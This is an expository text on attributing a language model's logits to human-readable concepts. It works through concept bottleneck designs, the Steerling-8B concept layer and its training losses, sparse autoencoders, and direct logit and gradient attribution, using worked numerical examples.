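# Attributing a language model's output to concepts, and what such attributions explain

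## Logits, concepts and three different questions about an output

A language model continues text by scoring every word or word fragment that could come next. Concept attribution splits one of those scores among ideas that a person can recognise, such as "sarcasm", "medical advice" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", and gives each a number. Whether these numbers explain the output depends on what someone wants to know about it and on how the model computes its scores from the text.

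### From text to scores

The first step cuts the input into tokens, the words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model acquired in training. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Both blocks add to what is already there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the computation at each position as a running sum:

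r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the hidden state after layer i, the list of numbers the model uses to represent that position. In a large model, this list has thousands of entries. The outputs of the attention block and the MLP are a⁽ⁱ⁾ and m⁽ⁱ⁾.

Call the final hidden state h. The output layer holds one row of weights, W_y, for every token y in the vocabulary. It multiplies h by that row entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token's raw score, or logit:

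ℓ_y = h · W_y

A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary:

p_y = exp(ℓ_y) / Σ_v exp(ℓ_v)

The program then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

In an invented example, a traveller pastes in descriptions of two hotels and asks for a recommendation, and the model answers, "I would book the Harbour Hotel, because it is quiet." Just after "I would book the", the token "Harbour" has a logit of 4.0 and "Central" has 3.4. If all other tokens have far lower logits, the softmax gives "Harbour" about 65% and "Central" about 35%. Adding ten to both logits would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the gap between the logits. This causes problems for an attribution to a single logit, which contains no information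 about the gap.

### Concepts as directions

None of the entries in h comes with a label. Most work on concepts starts from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, so that the model represents the concept by adding a particular vector. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea's popularity in part to a regularity in older word embeddings: the vector that leads from "king" to "queen" is roughly the one that leads from "man" to "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts the general claim in its barest form, with the hidden state as the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give each vector a coefficient, which allows a concept to be faintly or strongly present:

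h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_nw_n

The vector w_c is the concept direction, and the number a_c is the concept's activation at that position.

The evidence on how far this holds is mixed. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, scored 75% on analogies of the king-and-queen type but under 30% on a larger and more varied test. Lee and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers given the model's hidden states were only 62–75% accurate at telling white stones from black, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "your" stones. The model did represent the board as a set of directions, but they encoded whose stones were whose rather than the colors the researchers tried first.

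Not every concept is a direction, since several transformer models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions has plenty of support. For example, when researchers raised the activation of a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text shifted towards the bridge as a topic. But Lee and colleagues point out that this weaker claim is very hard to refute, and that evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to another. They add that the main theoretical results cover only the last layer, just before the output. This limit matters less for attribution than for other uses of the hypothesis, because the logits are computed from the last layer.

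A neuron, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word, is a single entry in the MLP's activations, taken right after the nonlinearity. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to match concepts to neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation, which Elhage and collaborators developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is superposition, meaning that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions.

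The smallest example in Shi and colleagues' survey shows why superposition can be useful. Two concepts share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if its concept is present and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 then means the first concept is present, and −1 means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is present. If each concept appears independently in one text out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand. Superposition also causes interference, in which an attempt to read off one concept can pick up some of another whose direction overlaps with it. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition, because two concepts on perpendicular directions also produce them if those directions don't line up with individual neurons.

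Recent work has strengthened the case for using single neurons as units of explanation. Arora and colleagues studied how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, and found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of the behaviour, roughly as few units as the best alternatives need. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a small number of active features at a time. It found that many of the learned features in later layers were effectively individual neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, these made up between 58% and 83% of all feature activations in late layers, depending on model size. A neuron's meaning is about as clear as a learned feature's when the neuron fires most strongly, but noticeably less clear over its full range of activation. A neuron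 may therefore represent one concept when it fires most strongly and a mixture otherwise, so it is still a poor basis for an account meant to cover every output.

### Two ways to get the sum

One can write h as a sum of concepts by building the model so that h has that form, or by fitting the sum to an existing model.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced that name for models with concepts built into them, and credited precursors from 2009. Its main example is a network that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. The network first predicts ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the grade from those predictions alone. A radiologist can therefore change the "bone spur" prediction and see how the grade changes. The best versions were slightly more accurate than a standard network that goes straight from pixels to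 a grade, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441. On a second task, naming bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best version was slightly less accurate than a standard network, getting 19.9% wrong against 17.5%. The bird model's final step was linear, so each species' score was a weighted sum of attributes. The x-ray model's final step was a small nonlinear network, so its grades can't be split into a sum of contributions from each finding. A bottleneck guarantees that the output is computed from the concepts, but the last step must also be linear to give each concept its own number.

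*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to text with Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with a layer of concepts between the transformer and a linear output layer. The paper defines a concept as a variable the model computes with, which someone can change to alter the output, paired with a description for people. In this case, the description is a short label, a one-sentence definition and a set of characteristic words. The description can be inaccurate even when the variable's effect is calculated correctly. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so the label could mislead readers about what is affecting the output.

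The fitting route usually relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. It turns each hidden state x into a much longer list of feature activations, almost all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the few that remain. In a common version, the activations are

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W_enc, b_pre and b_enc are weights and offsets learned in training. Each feature has a direction, and the rebuilt hidden state is the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its activation. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for. A person, or another language model, inspects the texts on which a feature is active and writes a description afterwards. For the labelled concepts in Steerling-8B the order is the reverse: the descriptions existed before the model did,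 and training pushed the variables to match them.

The routes also differ in what the output layer receives. In a model with a concept layer, it receives the sum itself. A model with a sparse autoencoder fitted to it goes on computing with its original hidden state, and the sum is an approximation of that state. In both cases something remains that no concept accounts for, the residual r. And because the output layer only multiplies and adds, a sum in the hidden state becomes a sum in the logit:

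ℓ_y = a₁(w₁ · W_y) + … + a_n(w_n · W_y) + r · W_y

Each term is one concept's contribution to the score of token y.

### Three questions about one word

Suppose the hotel sentence came from a model with a concept layer, and that two concepts stood out when it produced "Harbour". The contributions, again invented, were these:

| | To the logit of "Harbour" | To the logit of "Central" | Difference |
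|---|---|---|---|
| "quiet" | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| "sea view" | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| everything else | +1.7 | +2.1 | −0.4 |
| logit | 4.0 | 3.4 | +0.6 |

One question is how much "quiet" added to the score. It added 1.5, more than "sea view" did, which can be calculated directly from the activations and weights.

We can also ask what would have changed without a concept. Taking "quiet" out of the table lowers the scores to 2.5 and 2.1, and "Harbour" stays ahead with about 60%. Taking out "sea view" leaves 3.2 against 3.4, and "Central" moves ahead with 55%. The recommendation therefore depended on "sea view", although "quiet" contributed more to the score for "Harbour". This calculation predicts only one token and assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppressing a concept in an earlier layer may change activations in later layers. If the traveller had never mentioned noise, dozens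 of other activations might have been different, and a sentence that starts with "Central" will continue differently. To find out what would happen, we have to make the change and run the model again.

Interpreting an intervention also requires being clear about what the experimenter changed. Koh and colleagues stress that their edits change the model's predicted concept, not the concept in the world. A network may use swelling to grade arthritis because the two tend to occur together. Correcting its value for swelling can then improve the grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis in the knee. Finding a concept inside a model also does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues rank these claims on a scale of six levels. A claim near the bottom is that some procedure can recover the concept from the hidden state. A much higher one is that intervening on the concept changes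 the model's behaviour by the expected route. The top level requires an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

Was "quiet" the model's reason for recommending the Harbour? It is the reason stated in the sentence and has the largest number in the table, but philosophers require more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes between considerations that favour an action, considerations in light of which someone acts, and facts that merely explain what the person did. A chancellor might bring in a sugar tax that would reduce child obesity, but do it to help a husband's low-sugar drinks company. People can also have two reasons and act on only one. Someone may see that vacuuming early would save time and also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but do it purely to save time. Donald Davidson used cases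 like this to argue that the reason a person acts on is a cause of the action. If he is right, experiments can help answer the question, because they can show which of two candidate reasons made a difference.

On an influential view that the entry describes, causing an action is still not enough to be a reason for which someone acts. In an example adapted from Warren Quinn, a person has a brute disposition to turn on radios but sees nothing good about doing so. The disposition causes the action, yet the person doesn't seem to be acting for a reason. A concept direction that raises the logit of "Harbour" could similarly be a cause of the output without being a reason for it.

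Knowing which concepts are active does not tell us which proposition a model represents, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, "quiet" could be active whether the model represents the Harbour as quiet or as not quiet. A reason requires a whole proposition and an attitude towards it, since treating "the traveller gets a quiet room" as a goal is different from treating it as a fact. Chalmers uses thinner notions of representing and having a goal, in the sense in which a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target. These do not presuppose a mind, so researchers can investigate a model's reasons even if it has no beliefs or desires. To do so, they would have to show which proposition the model represents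 and what role it plays, which a list of concepts with numbers beside them does not show.

Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't reliably show which concepts produced it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the explanation comes from a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given and may not use whatever produced that answer. Suppose a researcher knows that "sea view" tipped the choice, but the explanation mentions only quiet. The computation behind the explanation may not have used "sea view" at all, or it may have used the concept without naming it. The transcript is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the model.

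## Calculating contributions in a model built with a concept layer

In Steerling-8B, the concepts are part of the calculation that produces each logit, so software can read off their contributions while the model runs. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the open weights in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the technical report in June. The model has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It uses 33,732 known concepts, which had names before training began, and 101,196 discovered concepts, which it learned without labels. A residual holds whatever neither group accounts for.

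### Between the transformer and the output layer

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to predict tokens that have been masked in a text. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over many passes, beginning where it is most confident (Guide Labs, *Steerling* package page). The prediction at each position can use everything in its own block and earlier blocks, but nothing in later ones. The concept layer doesn't require a diffusion model. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) also built it into models that predict the next token.

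On every pass, the transformer produces a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers for each position. Two small networks in the concept layer read it: f gives a score to every known concept, and g gives one to every discovered concept. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns each score into an activation between 0 and 1:

k = σ(f(h)) and u = σ(g(h))

Unlike the softmax, the sigmoid treats each concept separately, so dozens of concepts can have activations near 1 at the same position.

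Every concept also has a direction, which the model acquires in training and which stays fixed afterwards. Call it K_i for known concept i and U_j for discovered concept j. The layer multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + … + k_nK_n

û = u₁U₁ + … + u_mU_m

The residual is ε = h − k̂ − û, and the output layer receives

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

which by definition equals h again. Taking the dot product of each part with W_y, the output row for token y, gives the logit as a sum of three numbers:

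ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The known part splits further, into one contribution for each concept:

φ_i(y) = k_i (K_i · W_y)

The formula for a discovered concept is the same, with u_j and U_j in place of k_i and K_i.

Only the activation in this formula depends on the text. The dot product K_i · W_y is constant for each pair of concept and token, and since activations are never negative, its sign determines whether the concept raises or lowers the token's score. This limits what a contribution can explain. If "quiet" raises "Harbour" slightly more than "Central", as in the hotel table, it does so in every conversation, including one where the Central is the quiet hotel. Information about which hotel is quiet must reach the logits another way, perhaps through a discovered concept that is active in only one of the two cases, or through the residual.

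A sigmoid never reaches zero, so by default all of the nearly 135,000 concepts would contribute to every logit. The layer can prevent this by keeping only the most active concepts and setting the activations of the rest to zero. Whatever the rest would have added to the sum goes into the residual. In the last phase of their scaling experiments, which trained smaller models of the same design, Madsen and colleagues kept 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at each position. The pretraining settings for Steerling-8B give a limit of 16 known concepts.

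The cutoff makes attributions easier to read but also somewhat brittle. If the concept in 32nd place has an activation of 0.41 and the next has 0.40, the first counts in full and the second is dropped, and a trivial change to the prompt could swap them. Someone adding up contributions should also check that the list is complete. When no limit applies to the discovered concepts, all of them enter the sum, but the released model lists only the 64 most active at each position by default, so the listed contributions won't add up to the discovered concepts' total.

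### A worked example

The calculation is easier to follow with two numbers in the hidden state instead of 4,096. Let h = (2, 1), and let token A have the output row (1, 0.5). Two known concepts and one discovered concept are active:

| | Activation × direction | Adds to h | Contribution to token A | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.9 × (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 | 36% |
| Concept 2 | 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 20% |
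| Discovered concept | 0.3 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) | 0.15 | 6% |
| Residual | | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.95 | 38% |
| Total | | (2, 1) | 2.50 | 100% |

For concept 2, the contribution is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying the whole hidden state by the output row gives the same total, 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The residual is the largest item, so an honest summary of this logit would have to include the 38% that is not attributed to any concept.

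The contributions add up to the logit only because nothing rescales the numbers between the concept layer and the output layer. Many transformers normalise the hidden state just before computing logits, dividing it by a measure of its overall size. Steerling-8B does this earlier, right after the last transformer layer and before the concept layer. The concept layer's sum then goes straight into the output layer, which adds no constant.

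With the order reversed, each contribution would depend on all the others. If the model divided the final sum by its root mean square, a standard choice, token A's logit would be 1.58. Removing concept 1 would lower it only to 1.52, because the model would scale the smaller sum back up. With the actual order, removing concept 1 and holding the other terms fixed lowers the logit from 2.5 to 1.6, exactly the 0.9 in the table. The difference would be smaller in a real model, where a single concept makes up much less of the hidden state.

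### Turning contributions into percentages

The percentages for token A are easy to interpret because every contribution is positive. Now take token B, with the output row (1, −1). The hidden state and the activations are the same as before, but concept 2 and the discovered concept now count against the token:

| | Contribution to token B | Share of the logit | Share of absolute values | Share of positive contributions |
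|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | +0.9 | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Concept 2 | −0.1 | −10% | 6% | none |
| Discovered concept | −0.3 | −30% | 17% | none |
| Residual | +0.5 | 50% | 28% | 36% |
| Total used | | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Concept 1 accounts for 90%, 50% or 64% of the same output, depending on whether the total is the logit, the sum of absolute values or the sum of positive contributions. Dividing by the logit keeps the signs and makes the shares add up to 100%, but it fails when the logit is small. For a token with the output row (1, −1.9), the logit is 0.1 and concept 1 has a share of 900%. Dividing each absolute value by the sum of absolute values keeps every share between 0 and 100%, but it makes a concept that lowered the token's logit look like one that raised it. Using only the positive contributions leaves out the concepts that lowered the logit.

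The result also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after adding the known concepts' contributions. Concepts 1 and 2 together contribute 0.8 to token B, so taking the absolute value of their sum gives 0.8, while adding their absolute values gives 1.0. Madsen and colleagues summarise a model with the Concept Contribution metric, which adds first, so contributions from known concepts partly cancel when they have opposite signs.

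As in the hotel example, the concepts that contribute to a token's score can differ from those that put it ahead of a rival. Token A leads token B by 1.5. Concept 1 adds 0.9 to both scores, so it contributes nothing to this lead. Concept 2 contributes 0.6, and the discovered concept and the residual contribute 0.45 each.

The repository for Guide Labs' *Steerling* has a notebook that plots the fraction of each token's logit coming from known concepts, discovered concepts and the residual. Another notebook attributes longer stretches of text to known concepts only, using "normalized feature contributions". Including only the known concepts in the total can change the percentages a good deal. Concept 1's share of token A, for example, rises from 36% to 64%, although the model hasn't changed. A percentage is hard to interpret without its total, and percentages with different totals can't be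 compared.

### Whole passages and repeated passes

Guide Labs mostly reports contributions for chunks, short passages of one or more sentences. Madsen and colleagues add up a concept's contributions to the tokens that the model actually produced:

Γ_i = Σ_t k_{i,t} (K_i · W_{y_t})

Here t runs over the positions in the chunk, y_t is the token at position t, and k_{i,t} is the concept's activation there. The discovered concepts and the residual have sums of the same form.

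Summing contributions over a chunk favours concepts that are present throughout. A concept that adds 0.05 to each of 150 tokens totals 7.5, and ranks above one that added 3 to the single word that decided the answer. Positive and negative contributions at different tokens can also cancel out. The chunk ranking is a reasonable guide to what a passage is about and how it is written. To find out why a recommendation names one hotel and not the other, it is better to look at the token where the name appears.

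A diffusion model computes new activations on every pass. The sample code in Guide Labs' repository is set to generate up to 128 tokens in 128 steps, or about one token per pass. At that rate, the last position to be filled in a block of 64 has already gone through about 63 passes while the model filled the others. The formula has an index for the position but not for the pass, so it doesn't specify which pass's activations to use.

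The natural choice is to use the activations from the pass on which the model picked the token, since they are part of the computation that chose it. Running the finished text through the model again is simpler, but the position no longer holds a mask, so the input includes the token whose score is being explained. All four of the model's training losses cover only masked positions, so training never directly tested the model's activations or predictions at unmasked ones. Two analysts who use different passes could apply the same formula to the same sentence and get different contributions, both of which add up perfectly.

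### Why a concept was active

A contribution takes the activation as given. If "quiet" had an activation of 0.9, the next thing to ask is which words in the prompt caused that. Ismail and colleagues answer with Integrated Gradients, a method for estimating how much each input token affects a number inside a model. The calculation starts from the embedding of the mask token, which training has turned into a signal for "no information here", and moves in P small steps to the embedding of the actual token. At each step it measures how steeply the concept's activation is rising. The average slope multiplied by the distance gives the token's score:

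C(x, c) = (1/P) Σ_p (T_x − T_mask) · ∇w_c(T⁽ᵖ⁾)

T_x is the embedding of token x, T⁽ᵖ⁾ is the embedding at step p, w_c is the concept's activation, and ∇ is the slope. The same method estimates a token's effect on the output directly when a logit replaces the activation.

Together, the methods link input words to concepts and concepts to output words. The contributions of concepts to the output are calculated exactly, but those of input words to concepts are estimated along an artificial path from the mask token's embedding to the word's. Only the two ends of this path occur in training, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states on which they trained the model. The slopes in between are therefore computed at inputs the model never received in training. The mask token is still a better starting point than the usual alternatives, such as an embedding of all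 zeros, which an ordinary model isn't trained to treat as missing information.

Guide Labs also attributes outputs to training data, but with a different method, which retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that these passages caused the output.

### How training gives the variables their meaning

Nothing in the formulas makes a particular variable stand for sarcasm or medical advice. That is the job of training, which adjusts the model to reduce the sum of four losses:

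L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

In Steerling-8B, all four have a weight of 1. L_LM is the ordinary language modelling loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. The model computes those probabilities from h̄, after the concept layer.

The concept loss ties the known concepts to their names. An annotation system called Atlas labelled the training text chunk by chunk, joining sentences until they reached about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk but not where. The loss therefore starts from the probability that the concept is present at one or more of the chunk's masked tokens:

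k_c^chunk = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_{c,t})

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. The loss then compares the result with the label y_c, which is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 if not:

L_concept = −[y_c log k_c^chunk + (1 − y_c) log(1 − k_c^chunk)]

averaged over all known concepts and chunks.

An activation of just 0.01 at each of 150 tokens also gives about 0.78. The formula can therefore give the same score to a concept that is strongly present at one word and one that is faintly present everywhere. The limit on the number of active concepts discourages the faint version, and the language modelling loss may too, but no label specifies which word a concept belongs to. This is why Guide Labs reports attributions by chunk, and it is a reason not to read too much into a known concept's activation at a single token.

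Missing labels are another weak point. Ismail and colleagues write that an unlabelled concept counts as "unknown", not absent. But the second half of the loss penalises a concept for being active in a chunk without its label, so whenever the annotator overlooks a concept, training pushes the model not to detect it either.

### Teacher forcing

Early in training, the model's activations are close to random. If the output layer had to rely on them, the language modelling loss could also train the concept variables to carry any information that helps prediction, whether or not it matches their names. Madsen and colleagues counter both problems with teacher forcing. Some of the time, they replace the model's own k̂ with the sum of the directions of the concepts that the labels say are present. The variables can't carry extra information in those cases because the calculation doesn't use the model's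 activations.

For Steerling-8B, the probability of this replacement starts at 100% and falls to 50% by the middle of pretraining. It can't stay at 100% because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use, so the model must learn to work with its own activations. In a test on a smaller model, letting the probability fall to zero during pretraining made no difference to language ability. However, a language model acting as judge rated the match between concepts' names and the words they promote at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 50%.

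Teacher forcing is also a somewhat crude substitute for what the model does later. The labels cover whole chunks, so the replacement is the same for a sentence that mentions a concept and the sentence next to it, while the model's own activations can vary from token to token.

### Discovered concepts and the residual

The other two losses train the discovered concepts. Their target is what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the labelled concepts, and the reconstruction loss is the squared distance from it:

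L_rec = ‖û − (h − k̂_GT)‖²

where k̂_GT is the sum of directions that the labels call for. Madsen and colleagues write that the residual is zero when û hits this target. Putting the target into the definition of ε gives k̂_GT − k̂, which is zero only if the known concepts also match their labels. Otherwise the residual contains the errors in the known concepts. A concept that the annotator marked but the model failed to detect can thus still influence the output through the residual, where no attribution would show its name.

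The independence loss discourages the discovered concepts from repeating what the known ones already represent. It penalises covariance between the numbers in k̂ and those in û, meaning how far they rise and fall together across many tokens, so it detects only linear relationships. During the pretraining of Steerling-8B, the loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds, then rose sharply when masking had become heavier and teacher forcing less frequent. Some overlap between the two groups therefore returned late in pretraining. Where they overlap, part of a known concept's effect may be attributed to a discovered one.

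Steerling-8B's settings also stop the language modelling loss from adjusting the discovered concepts. These concepts are trained to reconstruct the model's hidden states without shaping them, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder, but they are trained alongside the model rather than after it.

Storing a separate direction of 4,096 numbers for each of the 101,196 discovered concepts would take a great deal of memory, so the model builds all of them by mixing the same 256 vectors. As a result, û can vary in only 256 independent ways, however many discovered concepts are active, and anything in the hidden state outside that range has to go into the known concepts or the residual. Madsen and colleagues compared this memory-saving version with a full one on a smaller model. The memory-saving version had about the same language ability, but the fraction of its prediction that went through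 concepts fell from roughly 90% to 80%.

The December 2025 design had no residual ε. Its output layer received only k̂ + û, so the concepts' contributions accounted for the entire logit. (Ismail and colleagues use the word "residual" for the part that the discovered concepts are meant to capture.) Guide Labs had added ε by the February release. Madsen and colleagues later trained a smaller model with and without it. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual cut the model's margin over guessing by nearly half.

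Steerling-8B's developers kept the residual and tried to limit its use by randomly dropping parts of it during training. This was probably the right decision for a model meant for use, but it gave up the most attractive property of the earlier design. Without a residual, a complete list of concepts accounts for everything that reaches the output layer, even if some of the concepts are obscure. In Steerling-8B, the list always leaves a remainder whose size varies from token to token.

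The concept layer makes up only about 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, compared with about 89% in a model whose transformer has 10 million. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within roughly 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in data and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. The scaling experiments are better evidence because they compare the same transformers trained with and without the layer. In these experiments, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with the amount of computation.

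### Other models with built-in concepts

Earlier language models of this kind mostly classified texts. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to score a text on each concept and then train a linear predictor on the scores. The linear step gives each concept an exact contribution to the chosen category, as in Steerling-8B. But the method needs several GPT-4 queries for every text, which restricted its tests to 250 samples from each dataset. The explanation also doesn't cover how GPT-4 arrived at the scores.

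*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Chung-En Sun and collaborators, removes the need for GPT-4 queries. Its models handle classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts, and the design also extends to writing text. The concepts come from ChatGPT and are specific to each task. For news articles, they include world, sport, business and technology news. Madsen and colleagues consider such concept sets far too narrow for training a general-purpose model, which must also handle code, mathematics and scientific papers.

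Explanations are easier to check with a narrow set, though. With a few categories and a linear last step, a person can read the entire table of weights and see how every concept affects every possible output. The same table for Steerling-8B's known concepts would need an entry for each pair of concept and token, about 3.4 billion in total. People can inspect only a tiny part of it, usually the few concepts that contribute most to an output they already find interesting.

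The idea of pairing labelled concepts with unlabelled ones came from work on generative models. Concept Bottleneck Generative Models, which Aya Ismail and collaborators introduced in 2024, add an unsupervised channel because no fixed list of concepts can capture everything in the input. A loss keeps the two parts separate by pushing the unlabelled part's vectors to be perpendicular to those of the labelled concepts. Steerling-8B's independence loss has a similar purpose but measures how the two sums vary together across many tokens. Two vectors can be perpendicular and still always appear together, so covariance is the better test of whether labelled and unlabelled concepts carry separate information.

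Developers could also add a concept layer to a finished model and continue training it, which would take much less compute than training a new one. Madsen and colleagues expect this to give weaker guarantees because fine-tuning has to rearrange existing representations, while pretraining shapes them from the beginning. Their argument is plausible, but their scaling experiments do not test it, because every model with a concept layer had it from the start.

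## Calculating contributions with concepts fitted after training

Most language models have no concept layer, but their output layers do little more than multiply and add. If we can write a trained model's last hidden state as a sum of concepts, we can therefore split its logits much as in Steerling-8B. The contributions of concepts in earlier layers are harder to calculate, because their effects pass through attention and MLPs before reaching the output.

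### Splitting a logit at the last layer

An ordinary transformer already has one such sum. Its last hidden state is the embedding of the current token plus the outputs of all the attention blocks and MLPs. Multiplying each term by the output row W_y gives its contribution to the logit of token y. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

The complication is the normalisation that most models apply just before the output layer, often by dividing the hidden state by its root mean square, s, and multiplying each entry by a fixed learned weight. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, use the fact that dividing a sum by s is the same as dividing each of its parts by s. So an analyst can run the model once, record s and give component c the contribution

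φ_c(y) = (c · W_y) / s

with the learned weights folded into W_y. These contributions add up exactly to the logit, but only because s stays at its recorded value. If a component were really missing, s would change too. In the normalised version of the earlier example, where token A had a logit of 1.58, this formula gives concept 1 a contribution of 0.57. Removing the concept lowered the logit by only 0.06.

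Calculating direct contributions takes little compute, so researchers often use them to decide where to run experiments. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on contradictory biographies of invented people. They used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers, to find the components that promoted the competing answers. The strongest contributions came from attention in the later layers. But in GPT-2 XL, replacing the output of the most effective single attention layer with its output on another prompt changed the answer in only about 24% of cases.

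An attention layer isn't a concept, however. To get a sum over concepts, researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to the hidden state. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the hidden state as the sum of the features plus a constant offset b and a reconstruction error e. With z_i for the activation of feature i and d_i for its direction, the logit becomes

ℓ_y = [z₁(d₁ · W_y) + … + z_n(d_n · W_y) + b · W_y + e · W_y] / s

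The error e corresponds to the residual ε in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs tried to limit its model's use of the residual during training, but ordinary training does nothing to discourage a model from using information that an autoencoder will later miss.

The usual measure of this error is the fraction of the hidden states' variance that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines public autoencoders for small Pythia models. Those that keep a fixed number of features fail to reproduce between 6% and 17% of the variance. This fraction doesn't measure how much of a given logit is missing. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds the earlier hidden state (2, 1) as (1.7, 0.8). The error, (0.3, 0.2), has less than 3% of the hidden state's squared length, but it supplies 16% of token A's logit because it points in nearly the same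 direction as the token's output row. An attribution should therefore report the error's contribution to the particular logit.

Models that cap their logits, such as Gemma 2, need one more correction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that products of feature directions and output rows describe Gemma 2's scores before the cap. The contributions therefore add up to the uncapped logit, not to the capped one that enters the softmax.

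*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses an autoencoder to split the output rows into features and leaves the hidden state whole. A logit then becomes a sum over features of the candidate token rather than features of the context. Training penalizes changes to the top token's logit, because two errors of equal size in an output row can affect that logit very differently.

### Features in earlier layers

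The last layer is the easiest place to calculate contributions, but often not the most informative. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that features near the output are usually best described by the tokens they promote, while more abstract features tend to be in the middle layers. An attribution at the last layer might therefore explain the word "Austin" by a feature that promotes "Austin".

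A feature in a middle layer affects the logit in two ways. Its direction stays in the running sum and reaches the output layer directly, and it also changes what later attention blocks and MLPs compute. The second effect isn't linear, so multiplying the activation by a fixed number doesn't give the feature's total contribution.

The simplest substitute is the slope. If y is the logit and z_j is a feature's activation, then ∂y/∂z_j measures how fast the logit rises as the activation increases slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the resulting estimate for small changes in many features:

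Δy ≈ Σ_j (∂y/∂z_j) Δz_j

Setting activation z_j to zero changes it by −z_j, so the feature's estimated contribution is z_j · ∂y/∂z_j, or activation times gradient. One backward pass through the model gives the slope ∂y/∂z_j for every feature. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the activation falls to zero. If a logit rises with an activation up to 1 and then levels off, a feature with an activation of 2 has a slope of zero and an estimated contribution of zero, although removing it would lower the logit. The book recommends treating large estimates as a shortlist to check by experiment.

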